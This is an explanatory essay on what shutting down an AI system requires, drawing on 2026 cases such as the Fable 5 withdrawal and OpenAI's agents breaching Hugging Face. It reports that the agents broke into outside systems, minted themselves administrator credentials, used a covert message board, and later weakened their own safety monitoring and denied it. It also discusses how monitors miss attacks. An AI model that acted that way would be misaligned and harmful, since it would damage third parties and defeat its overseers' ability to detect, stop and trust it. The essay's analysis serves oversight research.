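# Whether an AI system can still be shut down: the part played by developers' knowledge, access and physical reach

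## What it means to shut down an AI system

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it on every computer that matters and keeping it from starting again. Whether someone could simply switch off a dangerous AI and end the threat, as people often claim, depends largely on where the system runs and who can get to the machines in time.

A means of shutting down an AI system is popularly called a "kill switch", a term borrowed from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as a way for an organisation to rapidly halt a process that it believes is contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have had such systems for decades. AI companies are now building their own, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), though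 researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The word "switch" is a little misleading, since it nearly always refers to a set of measures controlled by several parties. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, interviewed by Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions".

The idea of cutting the power is about as old as the computer. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones) describes a series of radio talks given by five leading figures of British computing in May and June 1951. In his talk, *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on 15 May, Alan Turing (1951) said that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would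 feel greatly humbled as a species. He mentioned turning off the power only as a concession while making a point about human pride, and did not ask who would do it or whether it could be done from one place. He hardly needed to in 1951, when the Manchester computer stood in a single laboratory beside the people who ran it. In the same talk he remarked that a programmer need not understand how a machine's orders lead to its behaviour, any more than someone planting a seed needs to understand germination. He was talking about making a machine do something, but it is at least as plausible that one can make a machine stop without understanding it.

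Some machines are hard to stop for reasons unrelated to intelligence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, starts with the escalator, which anyone can stop by pressing a red button. Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. AI agents combine these difficulties and may also work around attempts to stop them.

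### The parts of a running system

An AI model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which training produces. Anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, means feeding in text or other data and computing an output from the weights. Each running instance is a copy, and for the purposes of shutdown, a stored set of weights that someone could start also counts as one. A company with many users runs many copies at once on servers with specialised processors, which is why Axios could report that the strongest systems have no single plug to pull.

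On its own, a model only produces output. To turn it into an agent, a developer or customer wraps it in an ordinary program that passes the model's outputs to tools and feeds the results back. In Perez's example, the model outputs a request to send an email, and the email goes out only because the program has access to an email account. The program logs in with credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys, and reaches the email service over a network. The program and the model usually run on servers belonging to different firms, and all of these machines need electricity.

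The division between model and program gives people a place to intervene. Perez argues that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces: revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection. This works only if somebody has a full list of the credentials and accounts. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on cutting the electricity to AI systems, notes that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts their operators did not know about.

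### Pausing, revoking, isolating, powering off and deleting

Switching off an AI system, such as an agent that does a company's purchasing, can mean at least five different acts, which differ mainly in what remains afterwards.

Pausing an AI agent suspends its task without deleting its memory, credentials or unfinished work. Anyone with the right permissions can then resume the task.

Revoking access takes away an agent's credentials. Axios describes a product that does this by blocking one request, one session, one agent or a whole account. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* stresses that such a control should sit outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it. The model and the program both keep running, though, so a program shut out of one supplier's website may try again, switch to another tool or find another route.

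Isolating the agent cuts its connections to other machines. It can keep computing, but its outputs can't reach those machines. An investigator may prefer this because the running state stays available for study. But a live copy remains, and it could act if someone restores the connection or has overlooked one.

Powering off a machine ends the computation on it. The AI system's weights stay on the disk, and the machine will run them again once the power returns. A sudden power cut may also corrupt the logs people would need to find out what happened.

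Deleting the stored weights works only if every copy is deleted, because the system can be restored from a forgotten backup. Deletion also destroys evidence, which is one reason the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would require developers to preserve the weights after a system is stopped.

None of these acts reverses what the agent has already done. Messages and payments it has sent are not recalled, and goods it ordered on Monday will still arrive on Thursday even if it stopped on Tuesday. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot of stop".

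An AI system is fully shut down when inference has ended on every copy that matters and does not resume, so people have to keep it shut down after switching it off. This may involve several of the five acts, but it need not include deletion, because a file of weights that nobody will ever run again does no harm.

### Levels of intervention and their owners

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the ways to stop an AI system into intervention levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which the system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control over the stop and the ability to carry out an order. They note that the owner may not be the developer. Every level has narrow measures and blunter ones, which disrupt more bystanders. For example, a network operator can block a single internet address or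 sever the links between many, and an owner at the infrastructure level can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

Perez describes in more detail who holds what when an agent is already in operation. The "deployer" is the firm that has put the agent to work.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What may carry on | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
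| Interfaces to tools and services | Use of that tool | The program, by retrying or rerouting | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program on that server | The program, restarted elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Answers to requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The compute hardware | Access to processors | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
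| The power supply | The equipment it feeds | Effects on other systems | Utility or data centre |

The model provider, usually the developer, controls two of the six places where someone could step in. The list is not exhaustive. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of agents that it had meant to keep apart, but they contacted one another through a shared store of software components. Perez counts that channel as another place where someone could have stepped in.

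Colgan and colleagues cover much the same ground with a sequence of escalating measures. The developer has a part in the early ones, which are monitoring, then voluntary disconnection and revoking credentials, then shutting down the model itself. The later measures do not involve the developer. The data centre's operator shuts down the building, then internet carriers and exchanges forcibly disconnect it from the network, and finally a utility, a grid operator or the government disconnects it from the electrical grid. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most damaging and least precise measure. The developer's measures come early because they do the least damage to everyone else, and the later measures do not depend on them.

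The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest, blocking an address or an account may be enough. If an agent has escaped its enclosure without its operator noticing, the response may require a combination of broader measures and much more coordination. Whoever gives the order has to know where the problem originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that measure and how to contact them. They also need a way to check afterwards that the stop worked. This check is easy to neglect, and it matters more when the system can falsify its own records.

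### Must the developer be the one?

Whether someone must know how an AI system is built, have access to its machines and accounts, and be able to physically reach its hardware in order to shut it down is a separate question from whether that someone must be the developer. One common view of AI control combines the two, holding that nobody can turn a system off once its developers lose this knowledge, access and reach.

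If no person can touch any part of a system, by remote command or by hand, no person can stop it. But access and physical reach can substitute for each other. An administrator with the right password can stop a system without entering the building, and a technician standing at the rack can stop it without the password. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall about stopping a system locally. Vermeer also said that defenders can use existing security tools to contain a system, provided they know where it is running. That condition requires only modest knowledge. "Knowledge of how a system is built" can refer to the inner workings of the model or to the layout of machines, accounts and services around it, and finding the right cable requires only some knowledge of the layout.

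The claim about developers is much weaker. During the same July 2026 test, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face ended the harmful activity with no knowledge of the model and no access to the servers it ran on. This was not a shutdown, because Hugging Face could act only on its own systems and could not have stopped the agents from running at OpenAI. But it shows that an outside party can stop an AI system's harmful activity while knowing almost nothing about the system.

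Colgan and colleagues describe an invented scenario of the reverse case, in which a developer fully understands its model but cannot shut it down. The developer licenses the model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The developer therefore cannot use its knowledge of the model to stop the agent. The data centre's operator could still end the agent's operation there, if someone could persuade or compel it to. The arrangement of licence and leased hardware is plausible.

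### The coverage condition and the time condition

If the developer's position does not settle the matter, something else has to. Two conditions do most of the work.

The coverage condition is that the combined reach of all the willing parties includes every copy that is running or would be restarted. Write *C* for the set of those copies, *W* for the parties willing to act (including any whom the law can compel), and *R*(*W*) for the copies that these parties can, between them, stop and keep stopped. Then a shutdown requires

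*C* ⊆ *R*(*W*),

that is, every member of *C* is also in *R*(*W*).

The parties' combined reach includes at least everything that each could stop alone, and it can include more. Perez notes that even at a single site, different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt, so they can achieve it only by acting together. A party that refuses to act adds nothing to the combined reach. A copy that nobody has located is usually out of reach too, although cutting the power to a whole building also stops any unknown copies inside, provided there is no backup supply. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" of a model and of all its derivatives under their control. The duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so a company could have complied in full while *C* was much larger than anything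 it could stop.

The time condition is that detection, decision and execution together take less time than the system needs to do the harm or to leave the willing parties' reach, whichever comes first:

*T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(execute) < min(*T*(harm), *T*(leave)).

The time available to shut down a system is counted from when the system sets out on its dangerous course, so it includes the time people take to notice. Colgan and colleagues state nearly the same condition as a caveat to their own analysis. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

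To see how the conditions interact, suppose a model has three running copies: *a* on its developer's own servers, *b* at a cloud host that offers the model to its clients, and *c* on a machine in a customer's office. Each party can stop only its own copy. If all three agree to act, their combined reach is {*a*, *b*, *c*}, which covers every running copy. The developer alone can stop only *a*, however well its engineers understand the model. If the customer refuses, *c* keeps running, until perhaps a court officer enters the office and unplugs the machine. The officer needs the address and a key but doesn't need to understand neural networks. If the customer also has a backup of the weights in a drawer and plans to use it next week, the backup belonged in *C* from the start, and the shutdown is not complete until the backup is dealt with too.

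Whether a shutdown works also depends on time. Suppose that *c* is the copy that misbehaves, that people need six hours to notice, three to agree on what to do and one to do it, and that serious harm would take a full day. Ten hours is then soon enough. But if the agent needs only eight hours to set up a working copy of itself on a machine that none of these parties can reach (whether present systems can do this is a separate, empirical question), the stop comes two hours late. *C* has gained a fourth member outside *R*(*W*), and acting faster from then on will not help unless someone with reach over the new machine joins in. If the parties had decided in half an hour instead of three hours, they would have finished after seven and a half hours and caught every copy, without understanding the model any better.

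A shutdown that meets both conditions may still cause serious disruption. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". In terms of coverage and time, an impossible case is one in which no group of parties, however willing, could reach every copy soon enough. In an extremely costly case they could, but only by blunt means, such as shutting down a data centre that hospitals and banks also depend on. Vermeer similarly judged in Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" but a global one would be almost impossible. He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026.

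## Stopping a model on its developer's own servers

The easiest model to stop is a hosted model, which runs only on machines its developer controls or has under contract. Users must send requests to those machines over a network, and the developer can refuse to answer. The developer could also cut the power immediately, but because it has paying customers, it would rather try several gentler measures first.

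### From one session to the power supply

Suppose a freight company's agent, which runs on a hosted model, starts booking lorries that nobody needs. The model's developer can, at minimum, end the session, a single continuing exchange between the agent's program and the model. Output stops almost as soon as the command arrives, and other customers are unaffected. But many such programs reconnect automatically when a connection drops, so a new session may open within seconds.

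To prevent that, the developer can revoke the program's key, the string of characters it sends with every request to identify itself. The change has to reach every server that checks keys, which normally takes seconds or minutes. The freight company's other programs have their own keys and keep working.

Revoking an agent's credentials works less well if the agent can find another way in or issue itself new ones. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident describes both. On 5 July, two weeks before it understood the scale of the problem, OpenAI revoked its test agents' credentials and took offline the shared software store they had broken into. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the open internet by a different route. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model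 found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking individual credentials achieves little against an agent that can do this until someone also replaces the signing key.

Suspending the freight company's account ends all its sessions and disables all its keys. This is about as fast as revoking one key but much less selective. If the company also uses the model to answer customers' emails, that stops too. A suspension does not affect anything the same people do through a second account, or through a cloud company that offers the model under a separate contract.

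The next measure is to withdraw the model from the interface that receives requests, which affects every customer. Each request names a model, and the developer's system passes it to a machine running that model. After the withdrawal, requests for the model fail or go to a substitute, while the developer's other models keep working. This can take minutes on the developer's own service, but every cloud company that offers the model has to make the same change. The withdrawal may also miss fine-tuned variants, versions trained further for a particular purpose, if the interface lists them under other names. The machines keep running with the weights loaded, and the developer's staff may have an internal route to them.

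Stopping the serving cluster, the group of machines that run the model, ends inference there for both customers and staff. Killing the running processes may not be enough, because large services use scheduling software to replace any copy that fails. It may start new copies within a minute unless an engineer also cancels the instruction to keep them running. A big developer has clusters in several regions, so someone must repeat the work in each. Other models that share the machines may stop too.

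If a data centre has no backup supply, cutting its power immediately stops every copy of the model running there, including copies nobody has listed. But somebody must first get to the electrical equipment or control it remotely, and every other customer in the building loses service. Copies in other data centres keep running.

Stopping the model does not cancel the lorries. The agent may also have set up tasks that run without it. If it has scheduled a job on the freight company's own computer to send tomorrow's bookings at six in the morning, an ordinary program will send them then, whatever the developer has done overnight. Only the freight company can remove that job, and someone there would have to think to look for it.

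### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer in a single evening. It had released them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that look dangerous). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners working on cyber-defence could use it.

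According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that offer its models, showed US officials a report on Thursday 11 June on how its researchers had got round the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

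The 90 minutes for which people often remember the episode was a deadline, not the time the shutdown took. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The deadline passed with the models still running. The written directive, an export-control order, reached the company at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

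IsDown, a service that copies other companies' status pages, recorded two public notices, apparently in UTC; the times here are converted to Washington time. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) puts Anthropic's notice at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after the directive. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced at 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Axios reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

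The technical work therefore took at most about four and a half hours, and may have taken much less, since people spent part of the evening working out what the order meant. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes a call that night in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the letter effectively required the company to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The whole process took about a day from Amazon's warning, and people spent most of that day deciding and arguing.

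The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its terms left American citizens free to keep using both. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service can refuse connections or payment cards from a particular country, but those checks would miss a French engineer living in Boston, who has an American address and bank card and may well have an American employer. If nothing in her account distinguishes her from the American colleague at the next desk, the company must cut off both or neither. A company that has to stop access immediately can be only as selective as its existing records allow, and Anthropic had no time to collect proof of nationality.

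The withdrawal also left Anthropic's other models running, and AWS told its customers they could keep using them. This reduced the disruption for firms that had already built the new models into their work, but didn't eliminate it. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), an account in the trade newsletter The State of AI, lists AWS, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot among the services that lost Fable 5. It reports that running sessions failed while new requests fell back to another model. An agent halfway through a long task could therefore have lost its work or finished it on a different model.

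Restoring access took much longer than withdrawing it. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and a US official quoted by Axios said the company hoped to show that it had already resolved the problem. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. It trained a new classifier and reported that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to follow.

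Perez observes that this reopening happened in stages and depended on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit restarts. The rules should cover them, because a shutdown lasts only until someone with the power to restart the system does so. In this case, the people who had ordered the stop also had to approve each stage of the restart. Without such an arrangement, a company under commercial pressure could restore a model as soon as news coverage faded.

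The episode shows that a developer can shut down a model it has access to. In one evening, and on an order it disagreed with, Anthropic withdrew a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, through several other companies' platforms. It needed no new insight into the model. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic knew where it was deployed. The government objected to what users could get the model to do. It did not allege that the model had copied itself or done anything to stay running, so the episode did not test whether a developer could find hidden copies or shut down a system that opposes its operators.

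The shutdown was probably incomplete. The directive left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models. Federal researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic compared Fable 5's results on Amazon's examples with those of other models. This work would be hard to do without running Fable 5, so some copies presumably kept running internally. That was harmless here because the government was concerned with who could use the models, but if the model itself had been the danger, those internal copies would have mattered most.

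### Copies inside the company

OpenAI faced that problem a month later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. It had to stop a whole family of research models that no customer had ever used and that had no public interface to withdraw.

The first alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July. After investigating it, OpenAI stopped the active runs of the cybersecurity test involved, and on 20 July it blocked the test from running. Early that day, its staff ended six groups of running software that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made for themselves, and disabled 311 folders of the software store that the agents had used as a message board. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family and locked its weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the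 model mainly responsible and the models derived from it. Someone then found another copy, a checkpoint (a version of a model saved partway through training) that had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI shut it down on 29 July.

That was ten days after the alert and six days after the report that everything was off. The delay is striking because OpenAI controlled the machines and had a very strong motive to finish the job. Once an engineer knew about the last checkpoint, stopping it was presumably routine. The slow part was the search, which the Fable 5 withdrawal had hardly required.

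Research copies of a model are easy to lose track of. A model on sale has a name, a price and customers who complain when it goes down, but training also produces a long series of checkpoints. Researchers adapt some of them, use others to teach further models, and store many in case they prove useful. A checkpoint with one occasional user looks much like an abandoned one. Anyone planning to shut down a model family therefore needs to have an inventory before an emergency, recording where each file is and which models came from which.

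To keep the models from restarting, OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. The company can bring particular models back into use, but only for specific work and under new restrictions.

Withdrawing an internal model can slow a company's own work even though no customer loses service. In the same month OpenAI took down an unreleased model, which its staff had been using, for further testing. An employee quoted in the newsletter thezvi called it a "well loved system" and said the decision reduced the company's internal acceleration. The staff who would have to report a problem with such a model may also be the ones who would not want to lose it.

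### OpenAI's revised emergency response

OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May one of its internal teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Stopping that one run might not have prevented what agents in later runs did. Under the time condition, however, the failure was in the decision rather than in detection or execution, because the staff knew what the agents were doing and could easily have stopped the run.

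The company published its new procedure on 26 August, in the technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It starts with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI systems check the text a model produces while working through a task, and the actions it takes, for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get round security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false.

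This rule would require responders to justify letting a run continue. In June they needed a reason to stop the run, and they did not think they had one. It is unclear whether the June alarm would have been severe enough to trigger the rule. If it had been, nobody could have dismissed it as false, because the agents really were scanning the network.

Other parts of the plan address the problems that came up in July. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company by type of work, type of agent or task, so responders do not have to find each run by hand. It is writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the staff it has paged do not answer within a short time. OpenAI says its end goal is a fully autonomous shutdown procedure for severe cases.

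OpenAI was still some way from that goal in early September, when it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described work on the related problem of preventing agents from escaping in the first place. This work included training and testing models in offline environments and having the company's strongest models try to break out of them.

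The two 30-minute periods allow up to an hour between suspicious activity surfacing and the decision to pause, and the pause must then be carried out. Even half an hour may be too slow. During the July intrusion, according to the technical report's timeline, an agent uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. By 05:04, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board, where any of the other agents could pick them up. If responders had been paged at the moment of the upload and had used their full half hour, they would have paused the activity just after the credentials had spread.

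The procedure therefore depends on the alarm coming well before the damage. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, leaving ample time. This is encouraging, but during its investigation the company had improved the monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour. Anthropic's results with its own monitoring, on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, were less encouraging. Axios reports that, of 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed half in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

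Monitors also have to be running in the right places. Before July, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. The company now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the requirement extends to every use in which the model has access to tools.

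Automating the shutdown would remove the half hour that people spend deciding, but it would also cause more mistaken stops. How much these matter depends on what is running. A false alarm during an internal test wastes a few hours of computing, so such tests are a sensible place to begin. Mistakenly stopping a model used by hospitals or banks would be far more serious, and a company might reasonably want a person to confirm the alarm first.

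An automatic stop would not help if the monitors failed to raise an alarm, because the same monitors would have to trigger it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents powered by its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported. The agents ran on OpenAI's own servers, so its staff could have stopped them at any point if they had known there was a reason to.

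## How much understanding a shutdown requires

A reason to stop an AI system is a piece of knowledge, and someone can have it without knowing how the system works inside. People who argue that nobody can switch off a machine that nobody understands usually run several kinds of knowledge together. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- the model's internal workings, meaning how it turns input into output;
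- the layout of the machines, accounts and services that it runs on and uses;
- its current activity;
- its dependants, meaning the people and systems that rely on it.

A shutdown almost always requires some knowledge of the layout and hardly ever requires any of the internal workings.

### Blunt, selective and safe stops

Take the freight company's agent again, and suppose that it also sets the temperature in the refrigerated lorries.

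One blunt way to stop a model is to cut the power to the building where it runs. Whoever does this has to know which building that is and whether it has a backup generator. They don't have to know which rack holds the model, what the agent is doing or who else rents space there, though any other tenants would lose power too.

A selective stop ends one agent and leaves the others running, or takes away one ability. To end one agent, an engineer has to know its key, its account and any software that would restart it, and has to pick it out from thousands of similar ones. Taking away an ability can often be done from outside the model too. If the agent should no longer book lorries, someone can close its account with the booking service. If the model should no longer explain how to break into computers, a filter can block most such requests, much as Anthropic's new classifier did for Fable 5.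 Removing the ability from the model itself, so that no wording brings it out, is much harder. Knowledge of the model's internal workings would help with this, and without it developers have to retrain the model and test whether the ability has gone.

A shutdown is safe if stopping the system doesn't itself cause harm. Suppose an AI agent managing freight is shut down while a lorry is carrying vaccines. Whether the vaccines stay cold depends on whether the lorry's cooler keeps its last setting or turns off when instructions stop arriving. The cooler's maker knows which it does, but the model's developer almost certainly doesn't, and could study the model for years without finding out.

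| What someone must know | Blunt stop | Selective stop | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal workings | Nothing | Nothing, except to remove an ability from the model itself | Usually nothing, unless the system reacts to the stop |
| Layout | The building and its backup supply | Keys, accounts and restart software | Also the order in which to stop things |
| Current activity | That something is wrong | Which agent is responsible | What the agent has left half done |
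| Dependants | Nothing, though the cost may be high | Whom to spare | Who or what the halt could hurt |

Even the crudest shutdown, cutting the power, requires some knowledge of what the system is currently doing, because people need a reason to do it. The best-known argument that control depends on understanding is largely about getting that knowledge in time.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he disputed the popular assumption that machines can do nothing original and so people can interfere with them at any time. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that could clearly beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that makers lack fully effective control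 over such machines. This is a weak argument about shutdown, because the programmer could lose every game and still turn the machine off.

The rest of Wiener's case is better. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour. But because the machine works faster than they do, they may understand it only long after it has finished, too late to prevent a disaster. He argued that human understanding of a machine must develop at the same pace as the machine's performance to be of use.

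He added that reflexes matter too. A driver who sees a wall ahead and understands the car and the brake perfectly well may still react too slowly to avoid hitting it. In the time condition, poor understanding lengthens *T*(detect) and *T*(decide), while slow reactions can use up the remaining time even when everyone understands the situation.

Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because the limbs send back no signal of their position. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but, in Wiener's words, "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

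Wiener's other examples fit the argument unevenly. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, and Wiener remarks that he might have drowned while searching his master's library for the spell to stop it. The boy knew when to stop the broom but had no means of doing so, and an off switch would have saved him. Wiener's bottle factory fits better. Its owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with bottles nobody will buy, having learned six months late that he should have stopped. He could have halted production at any time, but he lacked a fact about the market for bottles that even a complete theory of his machinery would not have supplied.

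Cutting a machine's power requires no theory of how the machine works, which is the obvious reply to Wiener. Turing made the same point about starting a machine when he compared a programmer to someone planting a seed. Perez gives a modern version of the reply, that conventional measures stop an agent's program whatever the model produces. Wiener's defenders can answer that somebody still has to know when to stop the machine, and that this does take understanding.

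It does, but often of a modest kind. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori of agents that drift across a line by way of small steps, each sensible in itself. A simple monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. So for ordinary drift, people can get a warning without a full account of how the model works. Whether they can use it is another matter, because an agent may take 3.7 steps in the time a person needs to open the alert. Wiener was right to worry about pace, then, and less clearly right that keeping pace requires understanding the machine. (A system that hides what it is doing, which a later section takes up, would be harder to catch this way.)

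Wiener advised that when people cannot intervene in time, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, but he offered no method for making sure.

A recent restatement puts his worry into symbols. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) for the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap between the two is

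*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

and it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The authors are careful about how little this establishes. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, so the subtraction is shorthand. A widening gap may still leave safeguards with enough margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

Both qualifications are reasons not to treat *pari passu* as a rule. It compares rates of growth, but whoever has to shut the system down needs to know whether the current margin is large enough. Understanding is also only one of the five components of control in this definition, so better means of interruption could make up for some of what people fail to understand.

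### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI had to stop the same agents. Hugging Face was defending its systems against an unknown intruder, which OpenAI had on its own servers without knowing it.

The agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems from Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise of its security records, and several warnings together pointed to a break-in. Staff then closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed the agents from the affected groups of machines, rebuilt those machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

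To do all of that, Hugging Face had to know how its own systems were laid out and what was happening on them, but it did not have to know what the intruder was. On the day of the disclosure, the company still did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were familiar. The repairs were standard, even though some of the flaws the agents found were new.

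The defence worked, but too slowly to prevent damage. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents went from running code in a single place to administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

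OpenAI, by contrast, had the weights, the training records and the agents' written reasoning, which gave it better access to the models' internal workings than anyone else. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. The alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. Its records also contained the address of OpenAI's software store and an outside account that the agents had used.

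OpenAI took "four days" to trace the attack to itself, counting from the disclosure on 16 July, or a week counting from the end of the intrusion. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared notes and found a matching set of passwords and addresses, which settled the question without anyone having to look inside a neural network.

Information was also poorly shared within OpenAI. Staff had come across the agents' message board in May and again in June, but when the software store failed in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand what it meant. Telling them about it would have helped more than a better understanding of the models.

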